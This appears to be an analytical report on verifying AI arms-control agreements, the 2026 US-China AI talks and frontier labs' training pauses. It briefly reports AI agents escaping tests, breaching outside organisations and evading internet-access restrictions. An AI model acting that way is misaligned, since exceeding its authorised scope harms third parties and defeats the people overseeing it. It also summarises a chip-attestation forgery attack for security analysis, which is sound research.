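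After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons and kept poor records, so it couldn't later prove that it had destroyed them. The inspectors suspected that Iraq's security services were hiding weapons and asked to see their offices and bases. These services also protected Saddam Hussein from coups and assassination, and Iraq repeatedly blocked the visits.

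Saddam had grounds for his fear. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on his security forces' communications. In December 1998, on the day the inspectors withdrew, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on targets that included those forces. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Iraq had therefore done much of what the Security Council wanted while behaving as if it hadn't. Fear of espionage may not have been the only reason. Saddam later told American interrogators that he had worried about looking weak to Iran. If so, even an inspection that revealed only the truth about his weapons would have hurt him by making him look weaker to Iran.

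### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two dimensions, which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI. Distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely the technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy, determines how much other information they see in the process.

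| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Missiles in silos: a distant look is enough and reveals little else | Warships: easy to recognise, but a visit on board may reveal radar, communications and tactics |
| Hard to distinguish | Uranium enrichment: inspectors need close access, but only to a few plants | General-purpose AI: inspectors need close access to systems that half the government uses |

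Vaynman and Volpe compiled a dataset of modern armament technologies and found that the record of arms control fits this scheme well. But rating a technology on either dimension requires judgement, and a researcher who knows that a treaty failed may be inclined to rate the technology it covered as harder to distinguish.

Katzke and Futerman are partly right that a superintelligence project would do better on both dimensions than AI in general. A building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. If a government put its project on a separate campus with no other customers, inspectors could examine the campus without seeing the computers that run the country's banks or air force.

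AI companies train each new model on chips that can also serve customers, rather than building separate campuses for superintelligence. An operator can move chips from one job to the other by changing the software. Reinforcement learning makes the two jobs even harder to distinguish, because the model has to make many attempts at each task, and producing them uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions. An inspector who saw a hall of busy chips might not be able to tell whether they were training a model or serving customers.

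A project's size is also only a temporary clue, because better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. Each step towards superintelligence is also a commercial product that firms and ministries will start to rely on, so integration will also increase.

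So the claim holds for a centralised project that needs the largest training runs, but it weakens over time. States could slow that weakening by agreeing to do their largest runs only at declared sites used for nothing else. This would be expensive, since the chips would sit idle between runs, but it would make the technology easier to inspect.

### What each method can prove

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. It sorts them into three groups: those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, those that need its permission to enter, and those that need special rules or features for chips. The table compares the main methods.

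| Method | What it can prove | What it leaks | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | That a large data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses | Little that a rival can't already photograph, unless the state shares detailed meter readings | Yes for large sites, poorly for small or disguised ones |
| Chip accounting | That declared chips are where their owner claims | The size and location of a state's computing stock | Partly, because smuggled and undeclared chips leave gaps |
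| Data-centre inspection | What hardware a site holds and, with good records, what it has run | Security weaknesses, customers and perhaps training methods | Yes for counting hardware; checking past use is mostly at the research stage |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret site or order exists, if documents support the account | Anything the person knows | Yes, but unpredictably, and much better in open societies |
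| Chips that certify their use | Which chip and software are running; in future, perhaps that a run stayed under a limit | Very little, if the design is sound | Partly for identity; not yet for use against a hostile owner |

Satellites can see the substations and rows of cooling equipment that a large AI data center needs. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, draw about 70 megawatts, and servers, networks and cooling might double that. Including that overhead, five thousand chips would need only about 7 megawatts, which a factory could disguise. Power readings also can't distinguish a training run from heavy customer use. If consumption at a site fell by half, the state might have paused its training, or the grid might have failed.

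Inspectors can check a state's chip declaration by asking to see a random sample. Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one that isn't there. But sampling tests only the declared stock. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for a very large undeclared training run.

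Two recent changes make counting chips harder. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it builds up its own chip industry. American sales records would not include chips made in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Chinese organisations have also rented computing power in other countries, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

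**Inspecting data centres.** To find out what chips did last month, inspectors need records that the owner can't rewrite. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model from DeepMind, proposes a way to get them:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that nobody can turn back into the model.
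2. The owner keeps a full record of each training run.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a permitted run that would have created it, and inspectors check the record by repeating small parts of the training.

The last step is the most revealing, because repeating the training requires the real data and the real model. The two states would have to do it on a computer that both trusted and that could send out only the verdict. The scheme also depends on chip accounting to find the chips.

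**Whistleblowers.** People can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as an order to prepare for a secret training run. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs he had taken inside it, and experts used them to estimate the size of Israel's arsenal. But informants can lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003. Chinese employees would also take a much greater risk by speaking out than American employees, who have some legal protection when they talk to Congress or a newspaper. Washington could therefore infer very little from a lack of whistleblowers in Chinese laboratories.

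Some advanced AI chips can already sign a digital certificate that identifies the chip and the low-level software it is running. In principle, a later design could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing anything else about it. That would come close to solving the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but a state with physical possession of the chip could tamper with it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) inserted a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys behind such certificates. They could then forge the certificates, including some used to verify work on Nvidia's AI chips, and a state would have far more money and time for such an attack.

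Since each method has gaps, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack. But even if each of six independent checks had only a 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have an 88% chance. That is far above the 18% needed in the earlier example, and nearly the 91% needed when racing alone was worth 100. Combining the checks would not help if they all missed the same hidden site.

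Even perfect records would show how a state used its chips but not why. A state with idle chips may be holding back, or it may be short of electricity, waiting for better hardware, or perfecting a method in small experiments before one large training run. A state caught conducting a forbidden run may want to dominate its rival, or it may have panicked because it thought the rival was cheating. Inspectors can report that a state kept an agreement during a month when it would have gained from breaking it, and the other state can judge its intentions from a series of such reports.

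### What carries over from nuclear verification

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same trade-off and took decades to find a partial way around it. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. The Soviet leadership rejected the proposal as a cover for spying. Satellites were soon taking such photographs anyway, and the 1972 SALT agreements relied on them for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Large-scale on-site inspections came only with a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

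The SALT negotiators limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then fitted more warheads to the missiles they were allowed. A cap on AI chips could similarly lead developers to work harder to get more out of each chip. The cap might still be worth having, as the launcher limits were, but it would not guarantee a fixed level of capability.

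A second idea from nuclear arms control, the information barrier, is meant to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secret data behind it. An instrument measures a warhead's radiation but shows inspectors only a green or red light, so they learn whether the warhead is real but not how it is designed. For AI, a sealed computer could read a developer's training records and report only whether a run had exceeded the limit. Both sides would need to trust the computer. The host would worry that it contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged its output. Nuclear laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1990s, but no arms-control treaty has yet relied on such a device to authenticate warheads.

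An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would leave undeclared ones unchecked, repeating a mistake made with nuclear inspections in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing missing, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples.

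Other parts of the nuclear experience don't transfer well:

- The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes. The computing power needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling.
- A spy can't copy a warhead. A spy who gets into a data centre can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, and the thief's state then has the capability without ever having trained it.
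- Plutonium and enriched uranium give off radiation and leave traces that inspectors can collect. A forbidden training run leaves only records and heat, and so does a permitted one.
- Governments owned most of the weapons that these treaties covered. Private companies own most frontier AI chips in the United States, so Washington would have to open other people's property to foreign inspectors.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic despite such differences. He concludes that, for AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, two preparations could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a modest inspection system early, with the authority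 to expand it quickly.

The analogy is weakest on timing. Fifteen years passed between SALT and the 1987 treaty, while the pause in Gan's main example lasts less than 19 months before faster catch-up makes it unstable. If states developing AI don't start building verification instruments until they want an agreement, the instruments probably won't be ready in time.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

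The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to inspections. China's Commerce Ministry reported in September that they had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington and endorsed the talks.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes nearly identical statements on that meeting from both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. Both promised another exchange in the autumn and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions inspection, limits or a common test.

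The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a software platform. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. A prompt warning could correct that belief, and China could check the warning against its own network records. But a government that had launched a real attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so a warning would be more credible if it came before the victim noticed anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the leaders met again, pointed out that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

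On 10 November Bessent described a slightly more ambitious plan. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which comes close to describing a perceived dilemma.

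Describing their testing practices to each other could weaken each side's belief that the other doesn't test for serious dangers, but it wouldn't show that either side uses the tests it describes. The two governments could go further at little risk by running the same tests on a model that both can download and comparing results. Many leading Chinese models can already be downloaded, and in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such tests don't require inspectors, but they cover only models that developers have released.

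### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account also announces an action plan for the whole relationship, not specifically for AI. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

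The White House hadn't published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting, so the American version comes mainly from officials' remarks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

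Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the official American account included it.

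It would also be very hard to check. As TechRadar observes, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer with four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is taking part in the decision, at least formally. A weapon that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, since the difference may be a single software setting. Under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, this is close to the worst case, because inspectors would have to examine the command systems that a state most wants to hide.

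| Measure | Belief it could correct | Is anything verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI talks | "They won't even discuss the danger." | Only that the governments have met |
| Incident channel | "That accident was an attack." | No, though the recipient could compare a warning with its own records |
| Exchange of testing practices | "They don't test for serious dangers." | No; a description of a test doesn't prove its use |
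| Human control of military decisions | "Their machines could start a war without an order." | No; neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance |
| Joint guardrails | None yet, because the terms are unknown | No |

None of these measures addresses the belief that matters most for a pause, that the rival would keep training if one's own country stopped. The talks could eventually address it. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in advance, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the next round would take place on 27 November. A useful early step would be a joint technical exercise, such as counting the chips in one data centre volunteered by each side. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't verify anything either, and inspection agreements followed much later. A modest start therefore doesn't prove that the talks have failed, but it also isn't evidence that either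 country is showing restraint.

### Why both governments refuse to slow down

Trump gave his reasons most plainly after the September summit. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. He put the lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He has also argued that regulation would stifle the technology's potential. After Shenzhen he spoke of joint safeguards but still said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent makes the more defensive argument that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

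In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and calls for equal emphasis on development and security. It also objects to technological monopolies and to measures that obstruct other countries' progress. That objection must have grown stronger when a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

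Trump describes a slowdown that would make the United States lose its lead, and China objects to restrictions that others impose on it. In these arguments, neither government considers a slowdown that both would join and both could check.

The United States and China also object to different methods. A leader that refuses to "open it up" has most to fear from inspectors who look at training records, and much less from satellites or a count of its chips. China has more reason to fear the count, because a list of its chips would show Washington where its export controls were failing and which buildings to strike in a war. Satellite and energy monitoring requires the least from either government, and each can begin without the other's permission. Anything more precise would probably require a trade, in which the United States accepted some scrutiny of its largest training runs and China some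 scrutiny of its chips.

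## Judging whether disclosure changed behaviour

A company may slow down after a rival's disclosure for another reason, such as an accident of its own or a law about to take effect. To find out whether the disclosure worked, an analyst has to establish whether the company received and believed the information, whether it changed its estimate of the rival, and whether it then acted differently than it would have without the disclosure.

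A company may believe a disclosure without revising its view of its competitor's intentions, or revise that view without changing its own conduct. For example, it may accept that the competitor has stopped a training run but expect the run to resume next month, so its view of the competitor's intentions hardly changes. Or its estimate of the chance that the competitor will hold back may rise from 5% to 8%, but it will keep racing because 8% is still below the 11% trust threshold in the earlier example. If a disclosure has a 70% chance of success at each of these three stages, it changes conduct only about a third of the time.

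| Test | Signs to look for | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The rival's staff rerun the published test, question the evaluator or repeat the finding in internal briefings | Politeness in public; interest in copying the method |
| Belief | The rival revises its forecast of the discloser's next model, or of what the discloser would do if others stopped | News from another source; a change of leadership; forecasts written to win a budget |
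| Conduct | The rival delays a training run, cuts spending or matches a commitment soon afterwards | Its own accident; a chip shortage; a new law; a share sale |

Conduct is the hardest to judge because nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the disclosure. The best substitute is to compare the rival with similar companies that never saw the disclosure. Suppose a company delays its next model by six weeks after reading a competitor's confidential safety report, while the comparison companies delay theirs by an average of four weeks because of a new law. The report probably accounts for about two of the six weeks.

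A public disclosure reaches all AI companies at once, so analysts seldom have a company that it didn't reach to use for comparison. They can still compare what a company did with what it had planned before the disclosure, and check whether the response fits the disclosure in subject and timing.

### Acting first in the laboratory

Two years after his survey of the Senate appeared, Plous published an experiment on whether one side can end a race by disarming first. He tested two strategies, Status Quo and Disarmament Initiatives, in both a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. Under Status Quo, a player matches the other side's moves, while under Disarmament Initiatives, the player cooperates unconditionally for a period before starting to match.

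Subjects' behaviour, attitudes and emotions stayed competitive in both games when the opponent only copied their moves. This would make sense if the subjects started out suspicious. A subject who expects an attack arms, the opponent copies the move, and this seems to confirm the subject's fear.

Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Judging by the payoff tables, this may be because a subject with trust-dilemma payoffs does best to hold back after seeing the other side do so several times, while one with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs can get 12 by exploiting that restraint. A rival's response to an initiative is therefore some evidence of which dilemma the rival is in, but it isn't conclusive, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma might also cooperate for a while to avoid later retaliation.

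In his 1993 article, Plous suggested that a clear, time-limited series of initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma. The time limit caps the loss from misjudging the rival. In the trust-dilemma table, a side that holds back alone gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get in an open race, so it loses 3 over three rounds. If the rival then holds back too, the side that went first gains 9 in every later round, or 90 over the next ten. The initiative is therefore worth trying if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of working. But if holding back alone were worth −100, the side would lose 303 over three rounds, and the initiative would not be worth trying even if it were certain to work, so a state that fears destruction has to start with something much smaller than a full halt.

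Small gestures also have a weakness, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, measured in an experiment with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. The experiment is especially useful here because it recorded beliefs and behaviour separately. Each game randomly paired two players, each either "benign", with trust-dilemma payoffs, or "hostile", with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the probability (a third, a half or two-thirds) that their partner was benign.

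The game had two rounds. In the second, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player instead earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. These amounts give a benign player a trust threshold of 50%. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how confident they were.

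When the first round was worth only a fifth of the second, hostile players often cooperated to win their partner's trust, and benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, benign players made nearly 85%. Participants' stated trust rose more when their partner cooperated at high stakes than at low stakes, and benign players who had just seen mutual cooperation were then more likely to cooperate again. But many benign players wouldn't risk cooperating at high stakes, so pairs of them cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

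The gains were smaller than theory predicts. Andrew Kydd, whose model Yoder and Haynes tested, had argued that benign states can always find a gesture of the right size to build trust, however little they have at first. Yet when players started with only a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. These players knew the exact payoffs and probabilities, which governments and companies never do. Disclosure may therefore change behaviour less outside the laboratory, although leaders who have dealt with each other for years know more about each other than strangers paired at random.

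### The missile gap

The missile gap is a good historical test because American officials eventually got nearly all the information they could have wanted about the Soviet arsenal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts that in the late 1950s, leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and could use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Army and Navy doubted this, but their dissent had little influence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

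That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory. By September 1961 photographs had covered enough of the suspected launch sites for the intelligence agencies to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four missiles, but even 25 would have left the United States ahead. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces were far stronger.

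Officials received the information, believed it and changed their estimate, so the photographs passed the first two tests. But the United States kept building missiles. Early in 1961 Kennedy had sped up two new missile programmes, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, and he did not reverse that decision after the September estimate. By 1967 the country had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, about 26 times as many as in 1961, and 656 submarine-launched missiles.

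One explanation is that the photographs corrected American beliefs about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the American buildup was a response to how many it might build. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, defence secretary since 1961, said that the Soviet Union had few missiles when he took office but could have built many more, and that the United States had insured itself against that possibility. He said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Satellite photographs could not show how many launchers the Soviet leadership intended to build.

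McNamara had managed the build-up and had reason to blame it on uncertainty rather than domestic politics, which is a less flattering explanation. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House staff told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara wanted. McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. If the story is accurate, the president and his defence secretary both knew that the extra missiles served no military purpose, and further disclosure from Moscow would not have changed their decision.

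The photographs may still have had an effect. Some Air Force generals wanted thousands of Minuteman missiles, but McNamara stopped at 1,000. He might have found that harder if the country had still believed in the missile gap. Judging the effect would require comparing the arsenal the United States built with the one it would have built without the photographs, and nobody knows how large that would have been.

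Timing probably mattered too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence could have delayed the deployment of these missiles. This is more plausible for 1957 than for 1961, when factories and military units already depended on them. The Manhattan Project was similar. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. When Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

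Correcting American beliefs also affected Soviet behaviour. Moscow learned from Gilpatric's speech that its bluff had failed, and many historians think Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

If an AI company builds data centres because it overestimates a competitor, it will still have the data centres and the debt it took on to build them after it learns the truth. Evidence of the competitor's real position should help more if it arrives before the company signs the contracts than a year later.

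### Anthropic's conditional restraint

Companies seldom say in advance which facts about their rivals would make them slow down. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its main safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment applied whatever its competitors did.

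Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action argument for the change. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The two commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

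| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
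| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The effect of a rival's disclosure therefore depends on what it reveals. Proof that every competitor had strong safeguards would commit Anthropic to a high standard, while proof that a competitor had nearly caught up would release it from a delay. A single competitor can't trigger the commitment to delay unless it is the only one at the frontier. For example, if only OpenAI proved that it had stopped training, Anthropic would have no new duty to delay as long as Google was close to a highly capable model.

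The revision is a case where beliefs about rivals led a company to loosen its policy. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That is evidence on the first two tests, though it comes from a company explaining why it had dropped an inconvenient promise. There is little evidence on the third. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the new wording did not cancel any pause that the old wording would have required.

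The new policy doesn't forbid pausing either, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the July version, so its duty to delay still depended on its rivals when the summer's pauses began.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that summer, and each had recently had an accident. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployed models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* later described how OpenAI had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations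 and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The comparison also shows why the lull is poor evidence of trust, since drivers slow down because of a hazard on the track, not because they have changed their minds about each other. Siegler mentioned a second possible cause, a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. A company expecting this vetting might delay a model regardless of what its competitors were doing.

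The next round of restraint, in September, also began with an accident. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Within days, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By then, OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation.

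| Act | What came before it | Link to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, July–August | The Hugging Face attack | None apparent |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training, August | Breaches by its own models | Similar timing to OpenAI's, but its own accidents explain it |
| Altman's promise of embedded evaluators, September | Amodei's promise of the same | Strong |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | None apparent |
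| OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | An agent's escape and poor test results | None apparent |
| Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, November | Its share sale and OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity scores | Possible |

Altman's promise is the clearest response to a rival. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that he replied directly to Amodei, calling employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same". He might have promised something similar anyway, since the Hugging Face attack had already increased the demand for outside scrutiny, but he would have had less reason to promise employee-like access specifically. The access OpenAI granted in November fell short of that promise.

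None of the companies appears to have slowed its training because a competitor did. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without announcing a delay. Zuckerberg argued in August that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). In September he thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models. Meta's delay therefore looks like a response to what it found in that model. China responded to the calls for a slowdown that the two sides could cooperate where each was strong, without slowing down, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li şirketlerin yapay zekayı "yavaşlatma" çağrılarının perde arkası sorgulanıyor*.

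Product releases continued too. International Business Times lists a new Claude model and a new ChatGPT interface on 7 October, and a workplace agent from Google the next day. These releases are weaker evidence of racing than they seem, because a model released in October finished most of its training earlier. The start dates of large training runs would show much sooner whether a rival's pause had any effect, but companies rarely publish them.

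Commercial motives complicate every case. Critics told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a joint slowdown could protect the leaders' position. According to TRT Haber, a September analysis by the Congressional Research Service reported some commentators' view that such a slowdown could cut the leaders' capital spending, raise their profits and support their valuations. A company with these motives would welcome a collective limit but have little reason to stop alone while its competitors kept training.

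That makes Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run more informative. Amodei announced on 30 November that the run would not start until at least January. He said the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He explained that Anthropic had raised the safety standard it required before starting the run. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees.

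Unlike the summer pauses, this one followed no obvious accident, and it gives competitors at least six weeks to gain ground. But it could have other explanations. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait. Amodei also used the same essay to argue for federal legislation, and a lawmaker would probably take that argument more seriously from a company that had just delayed its own model. Smaller experiments also continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

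Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours later. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The timing suggests that they had Amodei's essay in mind, or at least wanted to join the same debate. But a company can propose such limits without delaying any training.

January will give outsiders a better test than the summer did, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI or Google could record the planned start date of the next large run now, then check in January whether it has changed and what reasons managers recorded. If the date slipped in a month without accidents or new rules, and managers cited Anthropic's delay in internal records, that would be much better evidence that the company was responding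 to a rival than anything the companies said in September.
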